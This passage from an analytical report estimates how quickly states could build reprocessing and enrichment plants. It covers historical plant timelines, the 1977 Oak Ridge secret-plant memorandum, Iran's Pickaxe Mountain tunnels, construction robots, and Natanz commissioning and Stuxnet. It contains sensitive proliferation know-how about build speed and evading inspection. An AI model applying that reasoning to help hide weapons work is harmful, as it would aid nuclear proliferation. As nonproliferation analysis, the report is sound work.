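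| Plant | Built openly or secretly | Construction began | Construction finished | First separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T Plant, Hanford | Secretly, in wartime | 1943 | December 1944 | By early 1945 |
| Dimona, Israel | Secretly | No official date | No official date | No official date |
| Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea | Secretly; declared in 1992 | About 1987 | Unfinished in May 1992 | 1989 from IAEA samples; 1990 according to North Korea |
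| Trombay, India | Openly | 1957 at the earliest | By 1964 | 1964 |
| Second Sellafield plant, Britain | Openly | 1960 | 1964 | 1964 |
| First Jinta plant, China | Openly, with little official information | 2015 | By November 2024 | Probably late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Second Jinta plant, China | Openly, with little official information | Late 2019 | By November 2024 | Unknown |

Secrecy does not seem to have slowed construction. The two secret plants with known dates reached first separation in about two years or less, while the open ones with known starting dates took four years or more. But the plants had very different purposes. China and Britain built theirs to run at commercial scale for decades, while North Korea needed plutonium from one small reactor and was willing to start operating its plant before construction was finished.

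### The reactor as a second long project

Unlike an enrichment plant, which can start with natural uranium, a reprocessing plant needs irradiated fuel. A state that has no reactor must build one, run it, and let the discharged fuel cool before it can start reprocessing.

North Korea's reactor took longer to build than its reprocessing plant. Construction of the small Yongbyon reactor began in 1979, and it was operating in 1986. The first separation at the Radiochemical Laboratory came ten years after work on the reactor began, and building the laboratory took only the last two of those years. Iran was slower with its 40-megawatt reactor at Arak. It told the IAEA in 2003 that construction would start early the next year, and Boureston and Ferguson thought the reactor might be complete by 2010, but it was still unfinished when Iran concluded the 2015 agreement. India and Israel both had foreign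 help with their reactors. Only the United States, with Hanford's labour force, built a large reactor in about fifteen months.

Work on the reactor and the reprocessing plant can overlap, as it did at Hanford, but a plant finished early has nothing to process until the reactor has produced irradiated fuel. So for a state starting from nothing, cutting the plant's construction time from two years to six months might not bring the first bomb any closer. Other states can also notice the reactor early. American intelligence spotted the one at Yongbyon in the early or mid-1980s, while North Korea was still building it and some years before work began on its reprocessing plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory.

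A state with a nuclear power station would not need to build a reactor to get plutonium, because the station's spent fuel already contains it. But the state would have to take that fuel, which is normally under IAEA inspection. Boureston and Ferguson estimated that Iran's Bushehr power reactor, then unfinished, would make at least a couple of hundred kilograms of plutonium a year. Russia had said it would not supply Bushehr unless Iran agreed to send the spent fuel back.

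### The 1977 memorandum

The four-to-six-month estimate came out of an argument about reprocessing power-reactor fuel. After India's nuclear test, President Gerald Ford declared in 1976 that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. In April 1977 his successor, Jimmy Carter, went further and indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. Keeny calls this decision a distinct break with earlier thinking in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*.

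Much of the nuclear industry disliked the policy. *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors* (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004) describes how some critics argued that a ban on commercial reprocessing was pointless, because almost any country with power reactors could quickly build a crude plant in secret and extract the plutonium. Floyd Culler, an assistant director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a leading figure in American reprocessing, put together a team to prove it.

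In a 22-page internal memorandum dated 30 August 1977, the team estimated that a minimal plant could be operating four to six months after construction began, and that about a week later it would have produced enough plutonium for about two bombs. Theodore Taylor, a former weapons scientist, had made a similar point to Congress in 1975, saying that a plant meant only for weapons might need "only a few months for construction".

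Culler's engineers were among the most experienced in the world, so their estimate is worth taking seriously, but it may not hold for a new team in another country without that experience. They had also set out to show that the job could be done, and an estimate made for that purpose is likely to assume that most things go right.

If the memorandum was correct, the power reactors themselves were the danger, so the industry was reluctant to press the argument. Supporters of Carter's policy also had reason to play it down, since they were defending reactors without reprocessing as acceptably safe. Gilinsky and colleagues say the argument had little influence, though they accept that the memorandum may have made reprocessing sound somewhat too easy.

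### The General Accounting Office's review

Senator John Glenn asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into the claim. Its staff examined reviews of the memorandum by federal agencies and eleven individuals, including Manson Benedict of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading authority on reprocessing. GAO's *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) sensibly separated the questions of whether such a plant could be built, how quickly, and whether in secret, because the answers differ.

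GAO had little doubt that many countries without nuclear weapons had the technical means to build and run such a plant, or could acquire them, if they were in no hurry. Later history fits this judgement. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), a dataset covering 1939 to 2012, shows that the capacity to build nuclear weapons has been far more common than the weapons themselves.

The experts disagreed widely on speed. GAO concluded that four to six months was "not highly probable" but credible under some circumstances. The experts disagreed partly over when to start counting. The memorandum counted from the start of construction, but some reviewers wanted to include finding and training staff, buying equipment and choosing a site. Boureston and Ferguson report that including these steps increased the total to between 19 and 30 months.

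Both figures can be right. If construction took six months, a 19-month project would include thirteen months of preparation beforehand. A state might do most of that preparation without leaving a trace at the building site, so a satellite analyst could see only about six months of activity in a 19-month project. North Korea took about two years to reach first separation, which falls within the longer range, but this is partly coincidence, because those two years run from the start of construction and the plant was much bigger.

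Many of the experts also thought that a quickly built plant had little chance of working unless experienced people ran it. The memorandum answered this only by assuming that such people would be available. Experience matters because once a plant has begun treating spent fuel, heavy radiation prevents workers from simply walking in to fix a fault. Robots that can work in high radiation are one reason the old estimates may change.

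GAO could say least about secrecy because it had only limited access to the relevant information. The agencies told it that a secret plant would be at substantial risk of detection. The Department of Energy thought that this risk "would begin at the time of a national decision" and continue through every later step. GAO added that detection efforts were limited in what they covered and where they applied. Boureston and Ferguson, who read the same review, thought that most of the activity might escape notice for much, if not all, of the time.

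GAO did not think any of this should decide whether the United States allowed commercial reprocessing. American policy aimed mainly to limit the spread of legitimate plants. GAO did think the memorandum underlined the importance of deterring countries from diverting spent fuel.

### The small-plant argument after 2004

Gilinsky and colleagues revived the argument in a 2004 study published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. They held that countries like North Korea and Iran could readily build small secret reprocessing plants, and that exporters should therefore stop treating power reactors as safe for almost any buyer. They could also draw on work done since the 1977 memorandum. A 1995 report from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had reached similar conclusions about how modest the facilities could be. In 1996 a team at Sandia National Laboratories estimated about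 eight months of preparation before the first kilograms of plutonium, only a little longer than Oak Ridge's figure.

They also saw little chance of detecting such a plant until it was running and fuel was missing from a reactor's storage pool. IAEA inspectors were visiting those pools once every three months at best, and the separation itself might take days. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's program before 1991 and then badly overestimated it in 2003. Iran also hid reprocessing work, on a very small scale. Between 1988 and 1992 its scientists irradiated 7 kg of uranium oxide and separated a little plutonium from part of it, which Iran did not admit to the IAEA until October 2003.

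No state is known to have built a working plant anywhere near as quickly as four to six months. The Oak Ridge and Sandia studies were done on paper, and no one has published results from building either plant. T Plant, the fastest of the plants with usable dates, took about three times as long as the upper end of Oak Ridge's range, even with an enormous workforce. Iran's experiments stayed hidden for over a decade, but they produced far less plutonium than a bomb needs.

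This reply is a strong objection to the four-to-six-month estimate, but it does less to answer the worry that a state could build a plant quickly in secret. The states in the record were building plants meant to serve a reactor for years, and none is known to have attempted the kind Culler's team described. If a state had built one and kept it secret, it would not be in the record. Four to six months is best read as the minimum for an expert team that has already bought its equipment and chosen its site. For a government that has only just decided to try, 19 to 30 months is much more plausible, and even that assumes it already has fuel to reprocess.

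How quickly a plant can be built may matter less than the debate suggests. In his preface to the 2004 study, Henry Sokolski, the Center's director, wrote that the IAEA was considering checking spent fuel once a year in some countries, instead of every 90 days, partly because it expected an enrichment or reprocessing plant to take about a year to build. He objected that this works only if inspectors know that the country doesn't already have a secret plant. A government could spend three years building one and divert the spent fuel only once it was ready. Inspections at the reactor would then give days or weeks of warning, however long the plant had taken to build, unless someone had already discovered it.

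## Digging, building and fitting out: what robots could speed up

The robots on building sites in late 2026 mostly dig, trench, drive piles and carry materials. They do very little of the pipework, wiring and equipment installation needed inside an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Digging for a surface plant takes weeks or a few months, so today's machines could save little time. Faster digging could save much more time on tunnels, which take years. But the new driverless excavators work in the open. Outsiders also only partly understand why the best-observed recent tunnel project, at Pickaxe Mountain in Iran, has taken so long.

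### Excavators without operators

In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded by former engineers of the driverless-car firm Waymo, began paid work using excavators with nobody in the cab. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes projects in Nevada and Texas, including a water treatment plant and an earthwork job of several million cubic yards. The machines clear ground, cut and fill, and dig roughly to shape before more detailed work begins. A site manager sets the plan, and the excavator monitors its own progress and alerts a person if it gets stuck.

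Bedrock reportedly says its machines are close to a human operator in productivity, but Oitzman gives no digging rate. The best public measurement comes from earlier work under human supervision. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that Bedrock's excavators had moved over 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) at a factory site where the contractor Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards. Sundt's project manager said the robots made up about 10 percent of "our utilization".

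The figures do not show that the robots dug about as fast as people. Although 65,000 is about 9 percent of 700,000, the larger figure is what Sundt planned to move in the whole project, and ENR does not report how much Sundt had moved by then.

Daily output on an earthmoving job is a product of three numbers:

earth moved per day = machines × hours worked per machine × earth moved per machine-hour

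A robot that digs no faster than a person can still increase the total amount dug by working longer hours, or by letting a contractor who is short of operators run more machines. O'Shei (2026), in *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware*, stresses the longer hours, noting that running machines around the clock directly shortens schedules.

The gain from longer working hours depends on the schedule they replace. Routine loading at the Sundt site already ran 12 hours a day, seven days a week, so working around the clock could at most double output. Compared with a 40-hour week, it could at most raise output about fourfold. The actual gain would be smaller because machines stop for fuel and repairs. If a robot works 20 hours a day at 90 percent of human speed, it moves 1.5 times as much as an operator working 12 hours, and a six-week dig takes four weeks.

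A government in a hurry can get much the same result by hiring a second shift. Bedrock sells to American contractors who cannot find enough skilled operators, and mastering an excavator typically takes five years or more. A state that can order soldiers or its own construction companies onto a site may not have this shortage, and would then gain less from the robots than Bedrock's customers do.

How fast the excavators work also depends on the machines around them. At the Sundt site they loaded trucks driven by people, and an excavator must wait when it has no truck to fill. Bedrock's chief technology officer told Oitzman that speeding up whole projects would require excavators, bulldozers, trucks and graders that work together, which the company plans but has not yet deployed.

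The construction robotics industry is growing quickly from a small base. Bedrock raised $600 million in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*). O'Shei reports that its chief executive wants at least a hundred autonomous machines in commercial operation by 2027. The manufacturer Develon first put an autonomous excavator on a live site in June 2026 (MHW Magazine, *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction*). Until recently, the most successful construction robots were small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks, according to Thibault (2026) in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*.

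At a surface enrichment plant, much faster digging would save only a few weeks. The frame of North Korea's second Yongbyon plant was up in less than four months, and digging took only part of that time.

### Why tunnels are slower

Crews usually tunnel through hard rock by repeating a cycle of drilling, blasting, waiting for the fumes to clear, removing the broken rock and supporting the new opening. Most of these steps have to happen in order, and only a few machines fit at the end of a tunnel. So the main way to use more machines is to dig from more places at once, which usually takes more entrances.

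Mining companies have used driverless loaders underground for about two decades, since before Bedrock's excavators. Much of the benefit comes from extra working hours, because a driverless loader can work through a shift change or start before the air is safe for people. These loaders don't speed up drilling or rock support, though, and the crew that prepares the next blast still has to wait for clean air.

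Bedrock's current system could not work in a tunnel without changes. It finds its position with laser sensors and GPS, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Moves Earth With Autonomous Excavators*, and satellite signals do not reach underground. Engineers have other ways to guide machines in mines, so this obstacle is not permanent. Bad ground is a harder problem. Water or weak rock can delay a tunnel for months while engineers work out how to stabilise the ground, and a faster digger does not shorten that delay.

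### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, which Iranians call Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is a tunnel complex about two kilometres south of the Natanz enrichment plant. In July 2020 a fire, probably caused by sabotage, badly damaged the building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. The head of Iran's nuclear program then said Iran would build a larger, more modern assembly hall inside the mountain, as Rodgers recounts in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*. Work began late that year.

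In 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to carry out nuclear activities at Pickaxe Mountain. It has given the agency no further information about their purpose and has never let inspectors in, according to *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026). Analysts suspect that Iran may also want to enrich uranium there or turn it into metal. If the site is only a centrifuge assembly hall, it will never enrich uranium, and its timetable is evidence of how long tunnelling and fitting out take, but not of how long a whole enrichment plant takes to build and start up.

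The fullest account of the work is CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, published in September 2026. It relies mainly on radar satellites, which can observe the ground at night and through cloud. Flat desert returns a weak echo, while walls, buildings and graded roads return a strong one, so a comparison of images from different dates shows where the surface has changed. CSIS found three phases:

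| Phase | What the satellites showed | CSIS's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to April 2024 | Large changes across the site and much newly bared soil | Heavy construction and initial build-out |
| April 2024 to January 2026 | Little change, apart from some work in late 2025 | Consolidation |
| From January 2026 | Strong echoes along every road at once, with less bare soil; new concrete at entrances and on roads; workers removing excavated rock | A shift from excavation to probable construction inside |

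The table has no date for the end of digging, and other evidence suggests that digging went on into the second phase. *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain* (Taddonio, 2025) describes an investigation by the Washington Post and the American broadcaster PBS that found signs that tunnelling continued after the war of June 2025. The radar also cannot measure the rooms inside. Published estimates put the complex 80 to 100 metres down, but CSIS points out that they are based on the volume of rock removed, which would be about the same whichever way the tunnels ran.

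#### Did work speed up in 2025?

The Israeli and American bombing of June 2025 did not hit Pickaxe Mountain. That autumn, two Washington research groups studied similar images and disagreed about what Iran had done since.

Rodgers, writing for CSIS, compared images from 30 June and 30 September and concluded that Iran had "stepped up construction". By 30 September, a security wall surrounded the site, and Iran had extended two tunnel entrances and was covering them with gravel and sand. A Washington Post review found similar changes and a noticeable increase in excavated material, according to Kurdistan24's *After U.S. Strikes, Iran Increases Work at Mysterious Underground Site*.

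Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that the work was continuing much as it had before the war. They thought the images showed the late stages of construction, with no expansion of the site or acceleration of the work. Most of the wall was already standing by late March 2025, with gaps only on the west side. They attributed the change in the pile of excavated rock to work on finishing an entrance.

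The Institute has the better argument about 2025. Two images taken three months apart show that something changed, but showing that work sped up also requires knowing the pace before June. CSIS's later radar series provides that baseline, and it shows that the second half of 2025 was part of the quiet phase and that the surge began only in January 2026. CSIS still says excavation sped up between June and September 2025. Both groups could be partly right if Iran moved some crews to the entrances and the wall, where satellites can see them, without increasing the total work.

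#### The centrifuges

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain after the war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) dates the transfer to the autumn of 2025. David Albright, the Institute's president, told the Journal that Iran had "likely" moved centrifuges there, according to *Israel believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges to deeply buried mountain tunnels* (Edelson, 2026). CSIS said its images could neither confirm nor refute the claim, and no public evidence has settled it since.

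Even if centrifuges have been moved into the tunnel, they may be stored there rather than installed, since they are safer there than in a workshop that Israel could bomb. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, judged in July that the facility was not yet operational, so he evidently saw no conflict between that judgement and the claim that centrifuges had been moved in.

#### Nearly six years without a working plant

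CSIS reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, judging that the complex was probably not yet capable of enrichment. Construction was continuing, all visible vehicles were for construction, and Iran had not tightened security inside the perimeter. This evidence from outside the mountain makes a running enrichment plant unlikely, but it cannot show how much equipment is already in place. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the same month that images showed movement around the complex but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

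In *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex* (April 2025), the Institute for Science and International Security took the perimeter as a sign that Iran expected to start operating the complex "relatively soon", but Iran was still building it seventeen months later.

The rock probably caused some of the delay. Albright and his co-authors noticed water flowing steadily from one of the eastern entrances, the only one of four that Iran had not substantially stabilised by September 2025, and thought unexpected geology might explain it. The 21 quiet months that began in April 2024 are harder to explain. Crews may have been working inside, out of satellite view, or the project may have lacked money or equipment, or Iran may not have decided what the site was for.

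This makes it difficult to say how much time robots would have saved. The heavy construction phase lasted more than three years, so halving it might have saved Iran more than a year and a half, assuming that digging limited progress throughout. If Iran was waiting for a decision or for equipment, faster digging would not have started the plant any earlier.

A newer site suggests that Iran can dig much faster by conventional means. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes a complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Natanz and Isfahan, where visible work began in December 2025. The Institute saw one tunnel taking shape by April 2026 and another about two months later, and by 24 November it counted at least four active entrances. It calls the pace unusually fast, and no one has reported robots there. Lair, the analyst of North Korea's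 enrichment plants, thinks the site could be a missile base, and the Institute says only that it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. The entrances show when tunnelling started, but not how soon Iran could have a hall ready for equipment.

### Concrete, steel and utilities

On the surface, a building's pace depends on labour, cranes, deliveries and the time that concrete needs to harden. Builders can often remove the moulds and carry on within days, but engineers commonly specify the concrete's strength at 28 days, and some loads have to wait. A robot that ties reinforcing bars all night does not make the concrete harden sooner. The effect on a stage is easy to calculate:

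new duration = waiting time + working time ÷ speed-up

Suppose a floor takes five days of work and then five days to harden. Robots that doubled the speed of the work would cut the total from ten days to seven and a half, or by a quarter. Even if the work took no time at all, the floor would still need five days to harden.

Builders can avoid part of the wait by using steel frames, quick-setting mixes or concrete sections cast in a factory. These methods are old and need no robots. They suit a light industrial hall better than a reprocessing plant, which needs thick concrete shielding against radiation.

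Steel goes up quickly if the pieces arrive on time and fit. A factory can cut and weld them while workers are still digging. Welding robots also work best in factories, where the pieces are brought to them and the same joint recurs many times. Oitzman reports in the trade publication The Robot Report that the American manufacturer Tate, for example, has deployed 58 robotic welders across several of its facilities. On a building site, the welder usually has to go to the joint, often up a ladder or into a corner.

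Power, water and cooling systems need trenches, which robots can dig, and equipment, which has to be made and delivered. The engineering company Bechtel has used autonomous excavators to dig trenches for solar farms in Texas and autonomous pile-drivers on other projects, according to ENR. In New York State, another company's driverless loaders brought solar panels to installers as they were needed. Digging trenches faster does not make large transformers arrive sooner, and buyers in many countries have waited two years or more for them in the 2020s.

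### Installing the equipment

Fitting out is the physical stage where robots would matter most at a surface plant, but it is also where they have achieved the least so far. Workers do many different small jobs, including fixing supports, aligning equipment, joining pipes, pulling and connecting cables, mounting instruments and checking the previous crew's work. Only so many people fit in a hall at once, and crews often have to wait for others to move out of the way. Robots could help by working in the hall at night, but adding more machines would help less because they take up the same space as people.

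Robots already do some narrow interior jobs, such as marking out floors, drilling holes in ceilings and finishing plasterboard walls. Machines that weld pipes by travelling around the joint have existed for decades, but a fitter still has to bring the two ends together and clamp them. Wiring remains almost entirely manual because cables are floppy and each one goes to a different place.

Few independent measurements exist. The broadest is probably *Safety, quality, schedule, and cost impacts of ten construction robots* (2022) by Cynthia Brosque and Martin Fischer of Stanford University, who compared ten robots with the usual way of doing the same jobs. The robots were about 2.3 times as fast on average, but the median was only about 1.4. A few very good results raised the average, so the median is a better estimate of what a contractor should expect from any given robot.

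Even a 1.4-fold speedup is probably too high an estimate for fitting out a whole interior. Someone had thought each of the tasks compared worth building a robot for, so they were likely the easier ones to automate. The comparison also covers separate tasks, while a project's length depends on the critical path. If drilling takes a tenth of the fitting-out time and a robot does it 1.4 times as fast, the stage becomes about 3 percent shorter. There seem to be no independent field studies that would support a figure for pipe fitting and wiring inside a large industrial plant.

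General-purpose robots might eventually change this, because one machine could drill, lift and connect cable without a different design for each job. They would still need to work reliably in a half-finished hall, where the floor is cluttered and the drawings are sometimes wrong. If a robot installs a hundred fittings overnight but gets three wrong, correcting them later may take more time than the robot saved.

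### How fast people can already build

Conventional builders can be very fast when money isn't a constraint and the equipment is ready. In 2024 the AI company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center with 100,000 AI processors in 122 days. Nvidia, which made the processors, said that AI training started 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived.

Several things other than construction robots made this possible. The building already existed. The computers arrived from factories already assembled into racks, so the work in the hall was largely placing them and connecting power, cooling and network cables. The local grid could not supply enough electricity in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The company could also buy equipment that Nvidia produced in large numbers for many customers, which a state building a secret enrichment plant cannot do for centrifuges.

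China's new enrichment plants are a closer comparison, although China builds them openly for its power reactors. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, used satellite images to date the construction of the latest plant at Lanzhou. It started around October 2024 and had apparently finished by February 2026, sixteen months later. Zhang expects the plant to start operating in late 2026 at the earliest and to operate normally in 2027. At Hanzhong, where work also began in late 2024, the main building and cooling towers were complete by December 2025.

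Each of these Chinese plants should deliver 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year, 300 to 400 times the capacity needed to produce one significant quantity a year from natural uranium. They take about two years from first digging to expected first operation, only a little longer than the eighteen months North Korea took to install cascades at Yongbyon. The comparison is rough, because China has far more builders and a much larger centrifuge industry, but it suggests that construction time depends less on the amount of work than on the order in which people have to do it. A larger site has room for more crews, but at a site of any size they have to put up the roof before they install the centrifuges.

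If that is right, robots that only add labour will help less than their hourly output implies. They would help most where a shortage of workers is the main constraint, perhaps because a government trusts only a few hundred people to know about the project.

Finishing the building early does not always bring operation forward. *Rapid expansion of China's enrichment capacity at Emeishan* (Zhang, 2026) describes a plant whose construction began in early 2015, soon stopped, and resumed in late 2020. Construction was complete around November 2021, but the plant started operating only in 2023, more than a year later. The halt delayed the plant by several years, far more than faster construction could have saved. China had also planned the new Hanzhong plant since 2015 but made no significant progress until 2023. Zhang does not say why either project stalled, but slow excavation is unlikely to be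 the reason.

### What can happen at the same time

Overlapping tasks makes a project shorter. Factories can prepare steel, pipe sections and electrical cabinets while the foundations harden. Crews can start fitting out before the builders have finished, but dust, damp and vibration limit how early they can install delicate machines.

By far the most useful overlap is to make the process equipment while the building goes up, or earlier. In a simple model where installation starts only when both are ready:

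time to an installed plant = the longer of building time and equipment-making time + installation time

If the building takes six months, the equipment takes twelve months to obtain over the same period, and installation then takes four, the plant is installed after sixteen months. Robots that halve the building time don't change that total, because the finished hall stands empty until the equipment arrives. If the equipment is already in a warehouse, installation is finished after ten months without robots and seven with them.

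So construction robots would help most in a state that has already solved the harder problem of making the equipment. North Korea seems to have been in that position at the Kangson annex. If Israel is right about the centrifuges in Pickaxe Mountain, Iran may be too, and how soon its tunnels are ready would then matter more than how much its workshops produce.

Digging and fitting out can overlap less in tunnels than in surface halls. Broken rock has to come out through the same few openings that concrete, cable and equipment go in through, and nearby blasting can damage anything already installed. CSIS has evidence that Iran shifted from excavation to interior work in 2026, more than five years after the start, as you would expect if these jobs had to be done largely in turn.

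### Three cases for robotic construction

How much time robots save depends on which jobs they can do. A single forecast would hide most of the disagreement, so the table uses three cases to cover the range. The figures are working assumptions, chosen to be easy to add up, and the evidence for them gets much weaker from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Case | What robots do | Assumption for the physical work | Evidence |
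|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised machines | Dig, trench and drive piles on open ground, under human direction | Earthmoving output per day up to 1.5 times as high; everything else unchanged | Paid work since August 2026, but no public measurement of operator-free output |
| Robotic site trades | Most digging, building, pipework, wiring and installation | Work that depends on labour goes twice as fast; waits and deliveries unchanged | Extrapolation from single-task robots; no such site exists |
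| Robotic industry | All site work, and manufacture of the plant's equipment | Building and fitting out together take three to six months | Conjecture |

Supervised machines would save a state perhaps a few weeks at a surface plant. People would still plan the job, drive most of the trucks and free machines that got stuck. The new excavators have not been shown to save time underground, though a state with modern mining equipment might already have some of the benefit. This case needs no technical progress, but the equipment would have to reach the state. Bedrock says its kit can be fitted to an existing excavator within a day, but in August 2026 it was still deploying only new machines that it had outfitted and tested at its own headquarters.

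The doubling from robotic site trades comes mainly from longer working hours. If crews already work ten or twelve hours a day, robots that match their speed and run almost continuously would roughly double the output. The Stanford median of 1.4 is lower, but it comes from tests of early machines at single tasks. Waiting and deliveries would take as long as before, so total building time would fall by less than half. A six-month building job that is half labour and half waiting would take four and a half months. The same would apply to tunnelling, where bad ground increases the share of time spent waiting.

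Public evidence from building sites is not enough to establish how close such robots are. Excavators have progressed quickly, and Bedrock, founded in 2024, had paying customers for operator-free digging two years later. But pipe joints require much more precision than digging, which tolerates errors of several centimetres. A cautious reader could reasonably treat this case as a decade away, while someone impressed by the recent pace of AI might expect parts of it within a few years.

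A general-purpose robotic industry might also make the centrifuges or reprocessing equipment, along with the tools and parts for them, quickly and without years of trial and error by experienced engineers, but this is conjecture. Libya's failure showed that drawings and parts are not enough, so AI and robots would need manufacturing skill that no one has demonstrated for this purpose. The industry would also need materials, machine tools and energy, and a state under sanctions might lack all of them.

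The assumed three to six months is not much shorter than the seven months North Korea took at the Kangson annex, using ordinary methods on an established site and very likely with centrifuges already in hand. The bigger change would be that a state with no centrifuge industry and no stock of machines could, on this assumption, build almost as fast as one that had spent decades acquiring both.

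## Commissioning: testing, faults and repairs

If robots could build and equip a plant in three to six months, its operators would still have to get it working. Commissioning took more than a year at Iran's main plant at Natanz and about three years at South Africa's Y-Plant. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant has not entered service twenty years after its first tests with spent fuel. Artificial intelligence (AI) might shorten the time people spend diagnosing faults, but it can do much less about faults that appear only after months of running. It cannot shorten a regulator's review, though a secret plant would not face one.

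### Why an installed plant does not work at once

Operators usually test a new plant in steps, running each pump, motor and valve alone, then in groups, then as a complete unit without nuclear material, and finally with it. Each step can expose faults that the previous one could not, because parts that work alone may disturb each other when connected. When a fault turns up late, the crew has to stop, repair it and repeat some of the earlier tests, so it causes a longer delay than the same fault found early.

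In a large plant some faults are almost certain. Iran's early cascades at Natanz had 164 centrifuges each. Suppose that every centrifuge had a 1 percent chance of a defect, independently of the others. The chance that a whole cascade had none would be

0.99^164 ≈ 0.19

or about one in five. A cascade can run with a few dead machines, so operators don't need perfection, but they do need to know which machines have failed and whether more are about to.

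Iran went through these steps twice at its pilot plant. In 2003 it went from one centrifuge to ten in two months. It was finishing a cascade of 164 when it agreed to suspend enrichment that October, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025). After the suspension, it started again with a single machine on 11 February 2006 and moved to ten four days later. It began testing the full cascade with uranium in March and reported success on 13 April. The second attempt got further in two months than the first had in four.

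An enrichment plant can start up one cascade at a time, but a reprocessing plant is closer to a single production line, where a fault at one step can hold up the rest. Radiation also slows repairs, so a job that takes an afternoon before spent fuel is first fed in may take months afterward.

### Natanz: installed centrifuges and working ones

IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz's main plant and recorded how many were taking in uranium. The table gives some of their counts for the IR-1, Iran's first centrifuge model, as Iran Watch reports them. A cascade taking in uranium could contain broken machines, so the third column may overstate how many were working.

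| Date | IR-1 centrifuges installed | Taking in uranium | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 1,640 | 1,312 | 80% |
| June 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 | 68% |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 45% |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 57% |
| November 2011 | About 8,000 | 6,208 | About 78% |
| November 2012 | 10,414 | 54 of 61 cascades | 89% |
| November 2013 | 15,420 | 52 of 90 cascades | 58% |

The gap between the two counts is an upper limit on how many machines were waiting for repairs or tests, because Iran also left working equipment idle. In 2013 it installed 1,008 centrifuges of a newer model, the IR-2m, at the same plant. It had not fed uranium into any of them by November, when it reached an interim agreement with six world powers. It had done much the same at Fordow.

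The early months are more informative, because Iran was then starting cascades about as fast as it could install them. On 17 February 2007 Iran had two cascades installed in the main plant and running without uranium. By 13 May it was enriching in eight, and by early November in eighteen. So Iran was feeding uranium into a new cascade within three months of installing it, and probably within weeks.

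The cascades at Natanz received their first feed quickly but performed badly at first, and took about another year to reach respectable output. By mid-December 2007 the plant had made about 75 kg of low-enriched uranium, measured as the gaseous compound that centrifuges use. Over the next eleven months it made 764 kg, about ten times as much, with about twice as many machines running on average, so output per machine rose roughly fivefold. Part of that gain may have come from staff feeding the cascades less cautiously as they learned to trust them, which is as much a part of commissioning as repairs are.

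#### Sabotage

Some of the breakages at Natanz were sabotage by the United States and Israel, which attacked the plant's control computers with malicious software later known as Stuxnet. According to *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the operation was meant to cause continuous, gradual damage instead of one destructive blow. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges between late 2009 and early 2010. In mid-November 2010 it briefly stopped all enrichment at the main plant, then resumed on 22 November with 28 cascades, about one fewer than at the start of the month.

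Estimates of the delay vary widely. Some Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, while critics point to how soon the centrifuges were running again. The IAEA's inventories support the critics. The plant made 969 kg of low-enriched uranium in the year to November 2009 and 1,327 kg in the next eleven months, while Iran was replacing most of the broken machines. It made 2,580 kg in the year to October 2012. If sabotage set the plant back by two years, Iran would otherwise have reached that last figure by late 2010. That would have required running nearly every centrifuge it had installed, which it had not managed even before the attack.

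Production could still have grown faster without the sabotage. Between June and November 2009, the number of machines taking in uranium fell by 984, or six cascades, while Iran installed another 1,471. New machines that Iran had not started therefore accounted for more than half of the growth in the gap between machines installed and machines taking in uranium. Nobody outside Iran knows whether its staff held the new machines back because they were puzzled by the breakages, lacked something else, or had orders to wait. IR-1s broke often in ordinary use, which made a slow run of extra failures hard to recognise as an attack.

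### The Y-Plant: a failure after two years of running

All of South Africa's Y-Plant was running by March 1977, over two years after its first stages had started, but it produced no highly enriched uranium for another ten months. Stumpf, the head of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, attributed the ten-month delay to the plant's long "equilibrium time", which is how long it takes to build up the full range of enrichment from one end of the plant to the other (Stumpf 1995).

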